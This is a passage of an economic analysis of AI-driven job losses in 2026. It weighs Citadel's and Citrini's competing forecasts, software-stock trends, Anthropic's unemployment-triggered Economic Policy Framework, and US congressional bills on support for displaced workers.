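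The most detailed reply came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in Frank Flight's *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 24 February 2026. The paper reports that unemployment was 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% over the year, and the share of people using AI for work every day was fairly stable. Flight expects AI adoption to follow an S-curve, speeding up and then leveling off as the remaining uses become less profitable.

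Flight also argues that computing costs limit how many workers AI can replace. Automating most office work would take vastly more computing power than companies use now. That demand would raise the price of computing, and employers would keep people for tasks where AI costs more. In April, Flight added in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that AI's computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity, so doubling the complexity would require four times the computing power. The computing limit is a good reason to expect slower job losses, but it will loosen as companies build more data centers and models become more efficient.

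Flight's other main argument is that GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if output rises, at least one of them must rise too. Somebody receives the income from everything an economy sells, so this is a fair objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy.

But the accounting rule doesn't prevent a slump. An economy might produce $100 of goods, of which households buy $70 and everyone else buys $30. If AI raises the amount it can produce to $110 while layoffs cut household spending to $65, the other buyers have to spend $45 for the economy to sell everything it can make. If they spend only $33, GDP falls to $98 even though the economy can produce more than before. Spending still equals output, as the accounting rule requires.

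### Whether the loop has a brake

Citrini describes its cycle of layoffs and falling sales as "a feedback loop with no natural brake". Job losses grow without limit only if every 100 lost jobs lead to at least 100 more. If every 100 lost jobs reduce spending enough to eliminate another 40, losing those 40 eliminates 16 more, and the total settles at about 167. If every 100 eliminate another 90, the total is 1,000.

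One of Citrini's examples suggests that the number is well below 100. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its employees lose $30 million of income. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who spend part of it on electricity, buildings and staff, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending in the United States falls by the full $30 million only if nobody spends any of that money there. It could still fall a lot, because shareholders save more of their income than employees do and many AI chips come from abroad.

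Flight concludes that a lasting collapse in demand would require a sharp acceleration in adoption, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. Unemployment could reach 10% under much less extreme conditions. The US rate reached 10% in October 2009 because spending had fallen, without any such automation. A weaker version of Citrini's loop, with something to limit it, could also raise unemployment to that level.

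But Amodei's two figures can occur together only if the loop, which the Anthropic model leaves out, stays weak. Otherwise, his boom would turn into something like Citrini's recession.

The credit losses in Citrini's fifth step had not appeared by the summer. Private lenders had more than $500 billion in loans to subscription software companies at the end of 2025, or 19% of their direct lending, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In July, the bank's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) found that AI had not yet affected software loans at the American lenders it studied. It also warned that these lenders were charging borrowers less for risk than before, which left them with less income to cover losses.

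### Software shares by October 2026

The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April. Jose (2026) reported in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that by 6 October the index was up 5% for the year and at its highest level since November 2025. Analysts expected the sector's earnings to grow 20.6% in 2026, up from a forecast of 13.8% at the end of March. CrowdStrike's share price, which had been down 25% for the year on the day after Citrini's essay, had more than doubled since January. The index excludes Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, so its recovery does not show whether investors still fear for the legal publishers.

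Software companies' strong earnings are good evidence that customers were not yet replacing their software with homemade versions, but weaker evidence that they were not cutting jobs. Heavy cuts to office staff should reduce software sales, because customers would need fewer subscriptions. But software companies now also sell AI agents, and could earn more by helping customers manage with fewer people. Share prices can also rise because of job losses, and some investors already welcome layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

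The S&P 500 stood at 7,807 on 13 October, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). Citrini's scenario had the index near 8,000 that month, just before a long fall, so the wider market doesn't settle the matter either. The software sector, however, has departed from the scenario. Citrini had software companies in deep trouble by then, with ServiceNow cutting 15% of its staff as customers canceled subscriptions. In reality, ServiceNow's strong results helped drive the sector's recovery. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centers may make AI coding a bigger threat.

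## What governments could do, and what Amodei proposed

At Davos, Amodei called for government to help distribute the gains from AI and predicted that both parties would agree within a year or two. He expected growth to bring in so much money that "the budget may balance without us doing anything", according to Chiang's transcript.

In December 2025, Amodei told a New York Times conference that retraining was not "a panacea", though society would need some form of it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* (2025). In his January 2026 essay, he argued that billionaires should support a well-designed tax because they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob", as quoted by Fortune (2026). More detailed proposals followed on 10 June 2026, when Amodei published an essay on policy and Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework, a plan for the United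 States.

### The June framework

Anthropic (2026) sorts its measures by how much damage AI does to the labor market, with the unemployment rate as the main trigger:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for keeping staff, training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whom insurance doesn't cover |
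| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, public investment in work such as care and teaching, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income |

The middle level is the figure Amodei gave at Davos. At that level, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to make companies displace workers more slowly. These would have to apply to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to competitors.

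Some preparations would make sense at any level. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies and rules requiring AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. A small government unit would watch for early signs of trouble. States would also modernize their unemployment insurance systems, many of which took months to pay emergency benefits during the pandemic.

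The plan is less specific for more severe damage. For the highest level, Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" and lists taxes on AI use and a basic income only as candidates. The headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, is therefore too strong. Amodei goes a little further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it.

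Anthropic also committed $350 million. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page with the same title as the essay, divides the money into $200 million for policy research and $150 million for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. The $350 million would come to about $34 for each of the 10.2 million additional people out of work at 10% unemployment, which is enough to pay for trials of these policies but not to carry them out.

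### What an unemployment trigger would miss

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and published regularly. In the framework, Anthropic also tells governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but sets no thresholds for these measures.

That could leave a lot of hardship in the lowest category. People might leave the labor force, as economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected if AI progress is rapid, or keep their jobs at much lower pay, as in the flexible-wage version of Anthropic's economic model. Unemployment would not reach the 10% level in either case.

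The top threshold is unclear too, because the framework doesn't specify whether it refers to the 14.8% peak of 2020 or the much higher peak of the 1930s.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If someone who earned $80,000 a year takes a job at $50,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays them $15,000 a year for a limited time, usually up to a cap. This gives people a reason to accept a new job sooner and start building a new career.

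The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Its wage insurance was open to people aged 50 and over, so the economists Hyman, Kovak and Leive could compare workers on either side of the cut-off. Eligible workers were out of work for almost four months less and earned over $18,000 more in total, according to a summary by Karger and colleagues. The insurance also paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more income tax.

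Jamie Dimon has called Trade Adjustment Assistance badly designed. He could be right about the program as a whole, since the study tested only one part of it. Congress let the program lapse in 2022.

The results may not carry over to AI. Anthropic acknowledges that studies of wage insurance in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American study also covered older workers, whereas Amodei's forecast is mainly about entry-level jobs. A graduate who never gets a first job has no earlier wage to insure. And if many office workers are looking for jobs at once, helping one find work faster may just make another wait longer.

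### Training grants and tax credits for keeping staff

Evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed. Shorter programs that train people for particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly, and Anthropic wants to fund programs of this kind. They depend on knowing which jobs will still need people, and Amodei said at Davos that if someone asked him which career to choose, "the uncomfortable truth" was that he wasn't sure.

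Tax credits would reward companies that adopt AI but move workers into substantially different roles instead of laying them off. But a government also pays for workers who were never at risk. Suppose a company with 100 employees plans to lay off ten, and a credit of $5,000 per employee persuades it to keep them. The government spends $500,000 to save ten jobs, or $50,000 each. Limiting the credit to people who change roles reduces the waste but gives companies a reason to invent new job titles. Anthropic itself warns that the credits could invite fraud and prop up unproductive companies.

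If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, such measures could do harm by tying people's income more closely to employment just as jobs disappear. Anthropic therefore expects to phase some of them out if conditions approach the highest level. Amodei accepts the inefficiency in the meantime because he thinks AI's productivity gains will probably outweigh it.

### Unemployment insurance

At 10% unemployment, the priority is to let people claim unemployment insurance for longer. A federal program already extends benefits in states with high unemployment, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic would make extensions automatic and uniform across states.

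Research on the 2008 crisis and the pandemic suggests that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. Families also cut their spending sharply when benefits ran out, so longer benefits would help prevent the fall in demand that could turn the boom Amodei predicts into a recession.

The measures with the best evidence behind them poorly suit the people who seem most at risk. Regular unemployment insurance also misses new graduates, because it normally requires a work history. The framework's monthly payments would cover people who have searched unsuccessfully for a first job, but only once disruption reaches the 10% level. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has already fallen, with national unemployment close to 4%.

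### Whether growth would supply the money

Income support would be affordable if unemployment reached the 10% Amodei warned of. Paying $450 a week for a year to all 17.1 million unemployed people would cost about $400 billion, a little over 1% of GDP.

Fully replacing the pay that cognitive workers lose would cost far more. Korinek and colleagues put the cost at about 9% of GDP in their extreme scenario, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. For every $100 of GDP without AI, cognitive workers would have earned roughly $37. In the scenario, their pay falls by 31%, or about $11.50, while GDP rises to $132.

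The estimate is probably a little high, because the lost pay includes the old wages of people who have since found other kinds of work. Even after the transfer, everyone else would be more than 20% better off than without AI. Korinek and colleagues point out that no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to technological change.

Amodei was right that the economy would produce enough money, but the government wouldn't collect it automatically. According to the framework, the United States taxes labor much more heavily than capital, and in the extreme scenario all the additional income goes to capital.

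Suppose the government taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. Without AI, it collects $24 from every $100 of GDP. In the extreme scenario, it collects about $29 from $132, and the additional $5 covers only about two fifths of the $11.50. To cover the rest, it would have to raise the tax on capital income to about 24%, assuming investors didn't invest less as a result.

There is much less money to compensate workers when AI replaces people without adding much to output. In Korinek and colleagues' scenario with growth of about 5%, the bottom of Amodei's range, compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gains.

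### Taxes, basic income and capital accounts

The choice of tax affects how companies use AI. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would raise the price of AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. A tax on AI companies' revenue would apply even to those losing money. Raising the capital gains tax would affect anyone who profits from selling shares, including shares in companies that save money by using AI.

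A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. At $1,000 a month for each of about 276 million American adults, it would cost $3.3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of today's GDP. Nobody would have to prove that AI had taken their job. But $12,000 a year would replace only a small part of a laid-off lawyer's salary, and an electrician whose pay had risen by a third would receive the same amount.

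Universal capital accounts give people investments instead of an income. Republicans in Congress created accounts for children in their 2025 tax law, with a $1,000 government deposit for babies born in certain years. Anthropic would extend the accounts to adults, starting with young people entering the workforce and workers in exposed jobs, and let them withdraw money for retraining or moving. A $1,000 deposit growing 7% a year is worth only about $1,400 after five years, so the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job by 2030, as Anthropic admits.

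The existing accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to let them hold stakes in AI companies. This would give ordinary people a share of the profits. It could also increase demand for Anthropic's own shares.

### What economists and the public prefer

Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents which policies they supported. Among economists, 71.8% backed retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% backed a universal basic income and 13.7% backed a job guarantee, under which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. The public supported both the targeted and the broad programs.

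The economists' preference for training fits their forecast of 5% unemployment in 2030, the level at which Anthropic also favors training over a basic income. Their answers are a weaker guide to what they would support if unemployment were 15%. Training is still an odd favorite among the three policies, given its mixed record, although respondents may have had better programs in mind than the ones governments have usually run.

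### The objections

Unemployment is at 4%, so the obvious objection is that these measures are premature. Experts at a Senate hearing in July thought AI's biggest effect might be to change the tasks people do at work rather than to cause mass unemployment, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction.

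The objection is much weaker against measures with an automatic trigger. A law that extends benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5% costs almost nothing until then, and Congress would be slow to write one during a crisis. The objection is stronger against tax credits and capital accounts, which cost money immediately even if AI never causes mass unemployment.

GovAI also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI has caused. That is a serious problem for benefits reserved for people who lose their jobs to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by proposing better support for people who lose a job for any reason.

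In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that safety nets of this kind have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. The research on longer unemployment benefits is good evidence against this fear during a slump, when there are too few jobs however hard people search. It is weaker evidence about a permanent basic income, which would continue after jobs returned.

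Higher taxes could also slow growth. Amodei's view that governments can worry less about this is reasonable in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where the economy could lose a percentage point of growth without much harm. In the modest scenario, a badly designed tax could cancel AI's entire 0.4-point contribution to growth. That is a good reason to decide on the taxes now but not collect them until growth takes off.

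### Whether the issue has become bipartisan

By late 2026, Republicans and Democrats were cooperating on measuring AI's effect on jobs. Besides the layoff-reporting bill from Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, there is one promoted by Senator Banks (2026), an Indiana Republican, that would require employers to disclose when AI is a factor in a mass layoff. Its cosponsors include a Democrat and two other Republicans. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a broader AI bill that included workforce standards. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported in June that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the House bill.

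The main proposals to spend money on displaced workers came from Democrats:

- In February, Brian Schatz was planning a tax on AI companies' revenue. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reports that it would pay for retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, and help state and local governments hire displaced workers.
- In September, Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. The companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The Teamsters union and a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics praised the bill.
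- In October, Ron Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, with three Democratic cosponsors. It would create an allowance for jobseekers whom regular insurance misses, including gig workers, and "Transition Wages" for people who retrain after losing work to AI. A separate draft would tax data centers to fund help for workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

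Wyden's bill comes closest to Anthropic's plan for responding to 10% unemployment. Once unemployment reached 8.5%, it would let people claim benefits for 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Based on November's figures, another 7.6 million people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 8.5%.

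None of these proposals had become law by late October. Few state bills on AI job losses had passed by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Consider AI-Driven Job Loss Fixes* (2025). Connecticut and California have since passed laws that require employers to report layoffs but don't give workers any money.

Amodei's prediction covers 2027 and 2028, so it hasn't failed yet. He talked about sharing the gains from growth, but the parties have so far agreed only on collecting data. Of Anthropic's proposals, capital accounts are probably the most likely to win Republican votes, because they would expand a program Republicans created.
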